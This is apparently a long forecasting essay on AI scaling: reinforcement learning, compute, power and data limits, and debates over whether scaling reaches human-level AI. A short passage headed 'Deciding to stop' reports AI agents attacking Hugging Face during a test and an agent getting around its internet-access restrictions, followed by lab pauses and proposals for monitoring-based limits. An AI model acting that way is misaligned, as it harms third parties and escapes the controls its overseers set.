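Reinforcement learning depends on the model getting some answers right by itself. A base model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 0.8% chance of at least one success in a group of eight attempts, compared with 34% for a model that solves it once in 20. The stronger model therefore learns from far more hard problems.

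Experiments support this. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan et al., 2025) found that larger models learned mathematical reasoning with less compute and fewer examples. MIRI finds that models with more training compute score higher at every inference budget, and that performance stops improving beyond a certain number of tokens. Larger models gain more from each extra token on long, difficult tasks, while smaller models gain more on easier ones. So longer reasoning seems to multiply the benefit of scale on hard tasks and to provide some of the same benefit on easy ones.

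Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning, counting a problem as solved if any attempt was right. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both were given a large number of attempts.

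In a hypothetical example, a base model that succeeds on 2% of attempts at every problem would solve over 99% of the problems given 256 attempts at each. If training then made it always solve 80% of the problems and never solve the rest, it would stay at 80% however many attempts it had. Training would have made the model much more useful but also narrowed the range of solutions it tries.

In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) got a different result by training a small model for much longer on a wider range of tasks. The trained model succeeded at some tasks that the base model failed on every attempt. Epoch AI likewise says that reinforcement learning has enabled models to do some tasks, including many of METR's, that the earlier model could not have done with any amount of extra inference compute.

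For long tasks, the distinction between new and existing abilities matters less than it seems, because making a model more reliable at steps it can already do can bring a whole task within practical reach. If a base model gets each of 40 independent steps right half the time, it will finish the task about once in a trillion attempts. If its success rate on each step rises to 98%, it will finish about 45% of the time.

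If reinforcement learning mostly works with abilities that pretraining supplies, its limit will rise when the base model improves, and developers would have to keep improving pretraining to keep getting more from it. If reinforcement learning can create new abilities by itself, it could go on improving models after pretraining has stopped, though perhaps at great cost.

### Counting the same advance twice

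A forecaster who extends a past trend in ability and then adds a new advance on top can easily count that advance twice. Earlier advances contributed to the trend, so extending it partly assumes that more will come.

Epoch's Capabilities Index shows how large the error can be. Epoch AI took 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, kept the 17 that set a record, and fitted two connected straight lines to their scores. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before April 8, 2024, and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, which is 1.85 times as fast (90% interval 1.3 to 3.1).

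Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025. The table extends the trends two years from that point, assuming for the sake of argument that reasoning models caused all of the acceleration.

| Forecast | Score in November 2027 | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier trend | 171 | Reasoning brings no further gains, and progress returns to its old rate |
| Recent trend | 185 | Reasoning keeps bringing gains, or a new advance takes over from it |
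| Recent trend plus a similar advance | 199 | Reasoning keeps bringing gains, and a new advance of the same size arrives immediately |

Someone who expects 199 because "scaling will continue and there will probably be another breakthrough" has counted an advance twice, unless they have a separate reason to think reasoning will keep producing gains as it did in 2024 and 2025. If those gains run out, even 185 requires a new advance. The earlier trend also includes an advance, the change to Chinchilla's ratio of data to parameters.

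The gains claim avoids this problem because it assumes a fixed recipe and fixed post-training. A forecast for a larger run then includes no future advance, so anyone who expects one can add its effect to the forecast. Adding it to a trend over calendar time would count better methods twice, because the trend already includes them.

It is also uncertain how much of the acceleration came from reasoning. The 90% interval for the date of the break ends on August 19, 2024, several weeks before OpenAI released o1-preview. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* raises the same problem for METR's task lengths. One fit dates the start of their faster trend to February or March 2024, and several models on that trend don't use long reasoning. But Epoch AI puts METR's break in October 2024, so the date depends heavily on the fit.

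Individual scores suggest that reasoning was only part of the cause. Between March 2023 and April 2024, the record on Epoch's index rose by about 1.5 points, from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was not a reasoning model, then raised it by 5 points in about six weeks. By December, the reasoning model o1 had scored 10 points higher than Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The fitting method may also have placed the break too early. The two lines have to meet, so they can't represent a sudden jump. If reasoning models caused a jump in late 2024, the best fit could start the steeper line several months before it.

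Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of trend, allowing for jumps, by how well each predicted later models. A separate line for reasoning models best described the index, METR's task lengths and a combined mathematics score. That line began higher and rose about two to three times as fast as the line for other models. A fourth measure, in which models had only five attempts at unusual machine learning tasks and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

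The three measures that sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and reinforcement learning works best. An advance of this kind may add a lot in some fields and little in others. Epoch AI also notes that developers increased reinforcement learning and inference compute at about the same time, so the trends don't show how much each contributed.

### Reasons to expect another advance

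Past advances give a rough base rate for further ones. If advances arrive at random at a constant rate of r a year, the chance of at least one in t years is 1 − e^(−rt). The estimate of r depends on how many developments since the transformer in 2017 are important enough to count.

| Major advances counted in nine years | Chance of at least one in the next three |
|---|---|
| 1 (the transformer) | 28% |
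| 2 (adding reasoning models) | 49% |
| 4 (adding few-shot prompting and training on human feedback) | 74% |

The estimate for one advance is close to the 25% that Alexander gets from Lindy's law. All three estimates are probably somewhat high, because a period chosen to begin with an advance must contain at least one. Deciding what counts as an advance also takes judgment, and a forecaster who counts small advances should expect the next one to be small too.

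More research effort should produce new ideas faster. AI companies have far more researchers and chips than they had in 2017, and their models now do some of the research. But nobody knows how to reliably turn money and staff into new ideas, and much of the investment goes into products and larger versions of existing methods. The ideas that remain may also be harder to find.

Researchers can name candidates for a further advance, such as continual learning and world models. Researchers in earlier years could too, and many of their candidates, such as automated architecture search, produced little. But Gwern proposed combining pretrained models with reinforcement learning four years before o1-preview used that approach. A list of candidates is therefore little help in predicting which will work or when.

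Scale itself may be a better reason to expect further advances, because larger base models could make other methods workable, including some that researchers have tried and abandoned. OpenAI, for example, began to train models directly for reasoning only after GPT-4 had become good enough at reasoning. It is therefore reasonable to expect methods to improve over several years, but much less safe to expect an advance as large as reasoning training by a particular date, or to add its effect to a trend that already depends on such advances.

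## How much further compute and data can grow

The claim that scaling still has large gains ahead is about how much better a model would be if its pretraining run were, for example, 100 times larger. The claim could be true even if a shortage of chips, power or money prevents that run, but users gain nothing until a company can pay for the run and decides to do it. By contrast, a developer who runs out of new text can still build the larger model, but will get less from it.

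### The largest runs and the largest sites

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. The largest training run it knows of is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a figure that probably includes reinforcement learning. Companies may have done larger runs without disclosing them.

Future training runs depend on the data centers that companies are building now. Epoch AI measures their capacity in H100 equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip that performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. The record capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Colossus 1, built by xAI (now SpaceXAI), had 100,000 H100 equivalents in September 2024.

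If a developer used a whole site for 100 days, with the chips running at 40% of their maximum speed, each H100 equivalent would perform about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations.

| Site | H100 equivalents | Compute in 100 days (FLOP) | Multiple of Grok 4 | Tenfold steps beyond Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, July 2026 | 1.1 million | 3.8 × 10²⁷ | 8 | 0.9 |
| Meta's Hyperion, planned for January 2028 | 3.7 million | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 26 | 1.4 |
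| Record site in January 2030, at the planned rate of growth | 19 million | 6.4 × 10²⁸ | 130 | 2.1 |
| All of Stargate, at its 10-gigawatt target | 23 million | 7.8 × 10²⁸ | 160 | 2.2 |

Between Colossus 2 and Hyperion, the record would double about every ten months, which is slower than before. The third row extends that rate for two more years. Stargate is OpenAI's building program with Oracle and SoftBank. According to Quartz (2026), about 7 of its 10 gigawatts were planned by May. The last row is based on the assumption that Stargate's chips will be as efficient as Hyperion's.

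The announced sites therefore allow a training run with about 30 times the compute of Grok 4. A 100-fold increase by 2030 would require either a site not yet announced or a single run spread across most of Stargate. The claim that scaling still has large gains ahead covers increases of up to 100 times, so the upper end of that range is probably out of reach before 2030.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) points out that a data center's full capacity need not go to one training run, and using half of the site would lower these figures by 0.3 of a step. Using 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic roughly doubles a chip's speed, which would offset that loss. If a company has already made a secret run of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the figures are 0.6 of a step lower.

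An earlier Epoch AI forecast, also based on its estimates of data center capacity, is similar. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be able to do over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. Over 100 days, that comes to between 1.5 and 1.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI now expects the site to be completed in the second quarter of 2028.

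Training compute can't keep growing fivefold a year on this build-out. At that rate, it would reach about 1,400 times Grok 4's level by the start of 2030, counting from the model's release in July 2025. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs. Runs can't keep getting longer, because a rival who starts later with better chips and training methods may finish first. Without that third, growth would slow to about 2.9-fold a year, and compute would reach about 125 times Grok 4's level by 2030. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that a hundredfold larger model every two years was unrealistic, but that one every three years might be feasible.

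### Chips, power and money

AI companies can get more chips by taking a larger share of the existing supply. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the top developers together probably used less than half. But a company that starts with 10–15% can increase its compute at most seven- to tenfold this way, even if it ends up with every chip in the world.

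Power is harder to find in one place. The largest site in November 2026, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, could supply about 1,037 megawatts to its computers, more than San Diego's average demand. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at one site has doubled every ten months. The record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, so capacity per watt must have grown by about 40% a year.

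At that rate, chips would be about 2.9 times as efficient in three years. A site with ten times the computing capacity of Colossus 2, which draws up to 946 megawatts, would then need about 3.2 gigawatts. The largest planned site, Fairwater in Wisconsin, will have less than 2.3 gigawatts. A hundredfold increase in the same three years would take about 32 gigawatts, more than three times Stargate's target. Developers could connect several sites, but together those sites would still need that much electricity.

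Quartz puts the investment in Stargate's first seven gigawatts at over $400 billion, or nearly $60 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, a 3.2-gigawatt site would cost a little over $180 billion, and 32 gigawatts about $1.8 trillion. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together had capital spending of $413 billion in 2025, and projections made in May 2026 for that year were $600–700 billion. A training run would account for only a small part of a site's cost. If the equipment lasts five years, a 100-day run would use about 5% of its life, which comes to roughly $10 billion for the smaller site.

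Epoch AI projected that investment by those four companies and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Further growth would then depend on savings, loans or outside investors. In an August case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI still thought financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. The second tenfold step looks much more doubtful than the first, because investors would have to supply on the order of trillions of dollars before anyone had seen the results of the first.

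### How much text there is

Web text grows by about 3% a year, while pretraining compute has grown about fourfold a year, according to figures cited in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025). The total stock of text is uncertain because it depends on what counts as useful. One raw collection from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, contains about 240 trillion tokens, but developers discard most such text as duplicates or junk. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, which gives a rough idea of how much text a developer considers good enough. Books, private documents and transcribed video could add to either figure.

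At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the number of tokens a run needs grows with the square root of its compute.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens needed | Passes over 33 trillion tokens | Passes over 240 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 41 trillion | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 5 × 10²⁷ | 129 trillion | 4 | 0.5 |
| 5 × 10²⁸ | 408 trillion | 12 | 1.7 |

A developer who used only well-filtered text would have to repeat it about four times after one tenfold increase in compute and twelve times after two. The outlook for further scaling therefore depends on how much a model still learns from repeated text.

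### What a repeated token is worth

Muennighoff and colleagues gave the standard answer in 2023. They found that up to about four passes over the same text were nearly as good as new text. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, restate the 2023 formula:

effective tokens = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))).

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a fitted constant. If R* is 15, for illustration, four passes over the same text are equivalent to one pass over 3.7 times as much unique text, and twelve are equivalent to one pass over 8.8 times as much. More passes can never raise that multiple above 16.

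In this formula, another pass always helps a little. In practice, a model that processes the same text too often overfits, which means it starts to memorize the text and its loss on new text rises. Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models with up to 1 billion parameters and added a penalty that grows with R × N/U, so it is largest for big models on little text. They then tested the training setups that were best under each formula. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the best setup under the 2023 formula was seven passes with a 950-million-parameter model, which reached a perplexity of 19.3. Under the new formula, it was three passes with a 2.2-billion-parameter model, which reached 17.7.

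Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared training runs on repeated text with runs on new text. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 new tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, repeated tokens fell to half the value of new ones, on average, after about five and a half passes. For a fixed body of text, their fit predicts that loss stops improving near that point and that further compute raises loss, however the developer allocates that compute.

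Training on 33 trillion unique tokens for five and a half passes, at Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters, would take about 10²⁸ FLOP, or 20 times the compute used to train Grok 4. Hyperion could do close to that in 100 days, so good text and announced computing capacity would run out at about the same point. With 240 trillion usable tokens, the same calculation gives 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and computing capacity would run out before text. Both figures are only rough guides, because Chai and Xiong fitted their results to models with at most 361 million parameters.

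Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) make a much more pessimistic forecast in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*. They find that larger models gain less from repeated data. By their constants, unlimited repetition helps a 7-billion-parameter model trained at Chinchilla's ratio at most as much as adding new text 1.5 times the size of the original dataset. For a trillion-parameter model, the limit falls to 0.2 times. But their largest model had 600 million parameters, and they inferred the value of repeated tokens from a fitted formula. Chai and Xiong object that this method turns tiny errors in the loss into large errors in that value. When they measured the value directly, model size mattered little at a given ratio of tokens to parameters. No one has published such measurements for much larger models, so the value of a fifth pass over the data for frontier models is still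 a guess.

### Training when text is scarce and compute is not

Developers can also change how they train. Kim and colleagues limited themselves to 200 million tokens and asked how low the loss could go with unlimited compute. They used much stronger weight decay, which pulls the parameters toward zero and so discourages memorization. The best value for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one. They also trained ensembles, groups of separately trained models whose predictions are averaged.

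| Method | Estimated best loss | Equivalent increase in unique text |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition with the usual weight decay | 3.75 | None |
| Strong weight decay, as model size grows without limit | 3.43 | 2.3 times |
| Ensembles, as the number and size of models grow without limit | 3.17 | 5.2 times |

The last two losses are extrapolations, but an actual ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models was equivalent to having 3.75 times as much text. Serving an ensemble takes a lot of compute, so Kim and colleagues also trained a single small model on text written by an ensemble of eight. The small model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement at an eighth of its size.

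Later researchers have confirmed parts of this. Lovelace and colleagues found that strong weight decay reduced their overfitting penalty by about 70%. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) added a second training task, predicting the next token with some earlier tokens hidden. When combined with strong weight decay, this task improved the model about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. They also found that the penalty for scarce text grows with model size, whereas the Chinchilla law treats it as the same for every model.

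If a fivefold gain in data efficiency carried over to 33 trillion tokens, they would be as useful as about 170 trillion. Kim and colleagues expect the gain to persist, but they tested it only up to 1.6 billion tokens, about a twenty-thousandth of the 33 trillion. These methods also change the training recipe. If they are the only way to get good results from a run a hundred times larger, the gains claim in its strict form would fail near the top of its range, though larger runs with a new method could still be worthwhile.

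### Synthetic text

A model can write new training text, so the supply of tokens has no fixed limit, though the supply of information may have one. Qin and colleagues cite earlier work in which rewriting web pages in other styles made pretraining about three times as fast, and another study in which a mixture with about 30% rewritten text made it five to ten times as fast. In their own experiments, a small model rewrote each document up to 16 times, as questions, tables or lists of answers. This helped the smallest models more than plain repetition did, but their fit predicts almost no benefit for models with 7 billion parameters or more. This may be because a large model already learns from the original most of what it could learn from a paraphrase.

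That forecast applies to paraphrases written by a small model, and other kinds of synthetic text may do better. Kim and colleagues trained a new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of real text and text written by a model of the same size, and the new model outperformed the one that wrote the text. Their explanation is that the new model in effect combines two separately trained ones. Synthetic solutions to math or programming problems can also contain new information, because a checker rejects the wrong ones.

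Generating solutions and keeping only those that pass a check takes a lot of compute. A model with N parameters needs about 2N operations to generate a token and 6N to train on one, so if the generating model and the model being trained are the same size, generating the text adds a third to the compute needed to train on it. If only one solution in 16 passes the check, generation takes more than five times as much compute as training. Synthetic text can therefore relieve a shortage of data, but mainly for companies with compute to spare and in fields where a program can check the answers.

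### Why larger models cost more to use

The revenue from using a large model has to cover its cost. In December 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* listed Anthropic's prices per million output tokens as $75 for the large Claude 3 Opus, $15 for the medium-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $4 for the small Claude 3.5 Haiku. The article also cited a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic had trained a Claude 3.5 Opus, which improved with scale as expected, but used it to produce training data for Sonnet instead of selling it. If the report is right, customers received part of the larger model's gains through Sonnet.

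Memory is a separate obstacle. At one byte per parameter, a model with 2 trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes, but a server with eight H100 chips has only 0.64 terabytes. The model must therefore be split across several servers, and connections between servers are much slower than those inside one. Mixture-of-experts designs don't solve this, because the chips must hold every parameter even though each token uses only a fraction of them. The same memory must also hold the attention cache, which stores intermediate results for every conversation in progress.

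Newer Nvidia racks closely link 72 chips and have about 14 terabytes of memory, so models with several trillion parameters became practical for most companies only as these racks arrived in 2025 and 2026. Reinforcement learning was constrained in the same way, because the model has to write all its practice answers. A company could have had enough chips to pretrain a very large model before it was practical to post-train or sell it. This is a reason to expect delays in scaling, but not a permanent limit.

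### Deciding to stop

Companies may also choose to hold back. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a test. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28. Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). In September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI announced a wider pause on tool use by its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. These measures mainly concerned models that act and use tools, so they are weak evidence about whether a company would give up a larger pretraining run.

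In the post that reported OpenAI's losses, Pachocki asks developers to agree on common limits that would directly affect pretraining, based on loss and other measurements. Developers would not pass a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to meet a stated milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to the current method of monitoring models by reading their chain of thought. He fears that, as soon as 2027, AI systems could produce many improvements in pretraining too quickly for safety work to keep up.

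He does not specify a first limit. If developers set it at 0.70, the upper end of the range where he expects new transformative abilities, the limit would take effect within months at the recent rate of improvement, because OpenAI's unreleased model had already reached 0.732.

Unlike a limit on compute, a limit on loss would cover better training recipes as well as larger runs. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reports that Tenobrus, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, prefers a limit on loss for that reason. But it would still let developers improve their models through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, and it would require losses that can be compared across companies.

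Hindustan Times questions whether Anthropic and the developers of open-weight models would accept such a cap. Anthropic's chief executive has called for the industry to pace its progress, but thezvi notes that, in its stock-market filing, the company says this call "does not describe our own model development or release timelines." If the leading developers did agree to a limit, their published losses would level off there even if larger runs could still lower them, so this would not be evidence that returns to scaling had run out.

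## Whether scaling alone could suffice for human-level AI

A company could build a much better model with a hundred times the compute and still be far from human-level AI. Scaling maximalists believe that present methods will reach it without new ideas, given the compute and data that could exist this century. Some critics argue that these methods could never produce some necessary ability, however large the training run. Others argue that the methods might work eventually, but only at a scale nobody will reach. Either objection would refute maximalism if it were right, but cheaper chips and new data could overcome only the second.

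### The case for maximalism

Next-token prediction rewards a model for learning any regularity in the text, and people's writing draws on nearly every intellectual ability they have.

Predicting a text can be harder than writing it. A biologist may have spent a year getting the result a paper reports, while the model has to predict it from the description of the experiment alone. A model could therefore reach human level in biology well before its loss approached the irreducible level.

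Nobody has yet found a size at which pretraining stops lowering the loss. Transformer also finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. This doesn't strongly support the claim that scaling alone could suffice for human-level AI, since loss could keep falling while some abilities never appear.

Models have also kept gaining abilities that skeptics thought out of reach. The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back* reports on a June 2026 Stanford talk by OpenAI's chief executive. Altman pointed out that an OpenAI model had recently disproved a mathematical conjecture that people had long failed to resolve, and concluded that language models can find new knowledge. He called betting against further scaling "quite misguided." But he also said the models "seem much worse than people" on very long tasks that take a lot of judgment.

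Altman's remarks support the claim that scaling has large gains ahead more than they support scaling maximalism. Earlier in the year, he had bet that there was another architecture to find that would improve on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, took this as an admission that scaling won't reach AGI. However, Altman could expect a better architecture without thinking that AGI requires one. His two statements are consistent if he expects large gains from scaling and a further advance from a new architecture.

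Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, comes closer to maximalism. In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (February 2026), he said he still held a hypothesis from 2017 that he calls the "big blob of compute." Under this hypothesis, clever techniques matter little compared with seven factors: compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at larger scale, and two factors that keep the calculations numerically stable. He counts both next-token prediction and reinforcement learning as suitable objectives. He also said that Anthropic sees the same steady scaling in reinforcement learning, across a wide variety of tasks, as it saw in pretraining.

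Amodei's hypothesis leaves room for more new ideas than maximalism does. For example, reasoning training fits his list because it uses an objective that scales, and several more advances of that size could fit too.

Amodei gave a 90% chance that a "country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within ten years, and about a 50% chance that it would exist within one to three. He attributed about half of his doubt about the ten-year forecast to disruptions such as an invasion of Taiwan. The rest concerned tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. These odds are for reaching the goal by any method. He said that existing methods "may just be enough" but that he didn't know for sure.

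### Learning on the job

A language model's parameters stop changing when its training ends. It can adapt to what it reads during a conversation, but it starts the next one with the same parameters. Continual learning would let it keep improving from its own work, as a new employee does.

Patel gave Amodei the example of his video editors, who spend months learning what he and his audience like. When he asks a language model to pick the best clips from a transcript, it does perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job, and he can't coach it to improve over time as he could an employee.

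Amodei replied that models already have two partial substitutes. They start with far more knowledge than any person has, and they learn from their context, the text they can process at once. A million tokens of context would take a person days or weeks to read. He added that users of Anthropic's coding agent seldom complain that it hasn't worked at their company for a year, because it can read the company's code. Patel objected that programming is unusual because the code records most of what a newcomer needs to know.

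An editor who reads, hears and writes 20,000 words each working day goes through roughly 2.5 million words in six months, or 3.5 million tokens. A million-token context would hold less than a third of that, with no room for the videos themselves.

Amodei considers longer contexts an engineering problem. Developers have to train on longer passages and find enough memory to serve them. Patel pointed out that context lengths grew from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023 and then stayed in roughly the same range for two years. Users also report that models do worse as the context fills up. Amodei suggested that this can happen when a company offers a longer context than it used in training.

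If a long enough context can replace months of experience, the obstacle to continual learning is the cost of running models with such long contexts. But practice may change people in ways that notes can't. A surgeon who lost her skills couldn't recover them by reading a diary of her operations. If the same is true of office work, a model's parameters have to change as it works. Developers can already do this by continuing to train the model, but training on new material tends to damage older abilities, and every customer would need a separate copy. A reliable solution might well require a new method.

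Amodei thought continual learning had a good chance of arriving within a year or two, and that AI could earn trillions of dollars without it. He may be right about the revenue, but an AI that couldn't get better at a job over six months would lack an important part of human intelligence.

### Learning from little data

Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day for 20 years takes in about 220 million words, or 300 million tokens. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, roughly 100,000 times as many. Sample efficiency is how much a learner gets out of each example.

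In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and that this seemed to him the most fundamental problem. People also learn without a grade for every exercise. For example, a young researcher can pick up a way of thinking by talking to a mentor and reading the mentor's code.

A common reply is that evolution gave people much of what they need to learn quickly. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement, which were useful to our ancestors for hundreds of millions of years. He doesn't think it explains mathematics or programming, because neither existed until recently. If people learn those quickly too, he argues, they probably have a better general method of learning. He also allows that neurons may do more computation than researchers believe, in which case part of the gap between people and models might come from a shortage of compute.

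The human genome is too small for evolution to have passed on anything like a training set of knowledge, which supports Sutskever on one point. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each of which can store two bits, so it holds less than a gigabyte. DeepSeek's training data come to about 100,000 gigabytes at three bytes per token. Evolution could still have passed on a good way of learning, which Sutskever thinks the models lack.

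Amodei agrees that the gap is real but doubts that it matters. He places pretraining somewhere between evolution and a lifetime of learning, because models start from random parameters while a baby's brain already has a good deal of structure. On this view, pretraining happens once and produces a model that can then learn quickly in context. Patel asked why companies then build so many practice environments to teach models particular programs, such as Slack. Amodei answered that the purpose is breadth. GPT-1, trained on a narrow range of literary text, generalized poorly, while GPT-2 learned from a much wider range. When he gave GPT-2 a list of house sizes and prices, it continued the pattern with a rough linear regression, although it had never seen that list.

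The scaling laws suggest that adding parameters alone won't close the gap in pretraining. Chinchilla's formula, with its published constants, predicts that a model trained on 300 million tokens couldn't get below a loss of about 3.4, however many parameters it had, while Chinchilla's own loss was 1.94. The formula is less accurate for so little data, but the difference is very large.

Training a model on as little text as a person reads would therefore take a new method. Human-level AI may not require such a method, because developers can supply more text than any person could read. For most established subjects, low sample efficiency makes training more expensive but doesn't rule out success. It is a more serious obstacle in work with few examples, such as a new field of research, because more compute can't create the missing experience. In such work, maximalists have to rely on models learning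 in context or practicing on tasks where their answers can be reliably checked.

### Models of the world

Yann LeCun objects that almost none of today's AI agents have learned to predict the consequences of their actions. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he defines a world model as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the resulting state. An agent with such a model can plan by imagining several actions and choosing the one with the best predicted outcome.

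He also argues that text contains too little information. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* reports his calculation from November 2026:

- **Text:** A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the public text on the internet. At three bytes each, that comes to 60 to 90 terabytes, which he rounds to 100.
- **Vision:** A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. The optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second, which comes to about 115 terabytes.

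LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. But the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much a learner can get from them. Much of what a child sees hardly changes from one second to the next, while text is a compressed record of what people found worth writing down. Children born blind receive none of this visual data and still develop human intelligence.

Maximalists can also accept LeCun's conclusion and add video to the training data. Frontier models already process images, and maximalism allows any data that could exist this century. LeCun's calculation therefore counts in principle against training on text alone, but if developers can apply the same methods to video, it only supports using different data.

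LeCun doubts that scaling generative models could suffice for human-level AI, because they have to predict every detail of what comes next, even unpredictable ones such as how each leaf on a tree will move. His alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), compresses the scene into an abstract description and predicts only how that description will change. Transformer reports that a robot using one version, V-JEPA 2, moved unfamiliar objects on command. For now, robots can plan this way only for fairly short, specific tasks. JEPA may be better for video, but that wouldn't prove that larger generative models must fail.

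*Emergent World Representations* (2022) gives direct evidence that predicting symbols can produce a model of what they describe. Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small GPT-style network only on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, yet they could read the state of each square from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. But Othello has 64 squares and simple rules, and a list of moves fully determines the position, whereas text gives a much less complete account of the physical world.

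How much this matters for maximalism depends on whether human-level AI has to handle the physical world. Altman told his Stanford audience that world models matter for things like robotics. Someone who wants an AI scientist that works at a computer could accept that and still expect language models to suffice. LeCun also has physical competence in mind, so he and Altman are partly arguing about different goals.

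### Reliability and explicit rules

In *Expensive new evidence that scaling is not all you need*, Marcus recalls that he urged the field in 2020 to work on world models and neurosymbolic AI. A neurosymbolic system combines a neural network with explicit symbols and rules, which could help with tasks such as long multiplication. A person who knows the rule for long multiplication can apply it to numbers of any length, but a network that has learned from examples may have only an approximation that fails on numbers longer than those in its training data.

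*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* notes that Sutskever shared the concern about reliability, naming it in 2023 as possibly the hardest challenge for deep learning. If errors fell only in proportion to Chinchilla's reducible loss, reducing them tenfold would take about 3 million times the compute. Models have become more reliable much faster than that, but largely through post-training and longer reasoning. The objection is therefore strong as an argument about the compute that pretraining alone would require.

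It is less convincing as an argument about what networks can do in principle. A network can work through a long multiplication one digit at a time, which keeps each step simple, and check its work. It can also get an exact answer by writing and running a short program. Marcus could fairly call this a neurosymbolic system, because a conventional computer carries out the explicit rule. Maximalists could reply that nobody built the rule in, because the model learned to write the program during training. Whether the program interpreter counts as a new idea depends on which year's methods the maximalists said would be enough.

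Abstraction is harder to delegate to a program, because a model must identify which concept applies to an unfamiliar problem before it can write the right rule.

### How predicted limits turned out

The record includes limits that disappeared with scale, limits that needed a new method and limits that remain.

| Limit | Early evidence or prediction | Later result | What probably made the difference |
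|---|---|---|---|
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | GPT-3 did no better than chance (2020) | PaLM scored above chance (2022) | About eight times the training compute |
| Knowing that an object on a table moves with the table | LeCun said text could never teach it (January 2022) | Chatbots could answer such questions by 2023 | Larger models and post-training |
| Inferring a rule from a few colored grids (ARC-AGI-1) | GPT-3 scored 0% (2020) and GPT-4o about 5% (2024) | OpenAI's o3 scored about 76% (December 2024) | Reasoning training and more inference compute |
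| Working out unfamiliar interactive games (ARC-AGI-3) | The best model scored 0.5% (March 2026) | GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% (September 2026) | Unknown |
| Exercising judgment over very long tasks | Altman said models were much worse than people (June 2026) | | |

LeCun made his prediction about the table on Lex Fridman's podcast, where he said that the necessary information wasn't in any text, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. One wrong example doesn't refute his whole argument, and a model may answer questions about tables without being able to move one. But the mistake does show how hard it is to judge what text contains, because a model may be able to infer a fact nobody wrote down by combining many sentences about related things.

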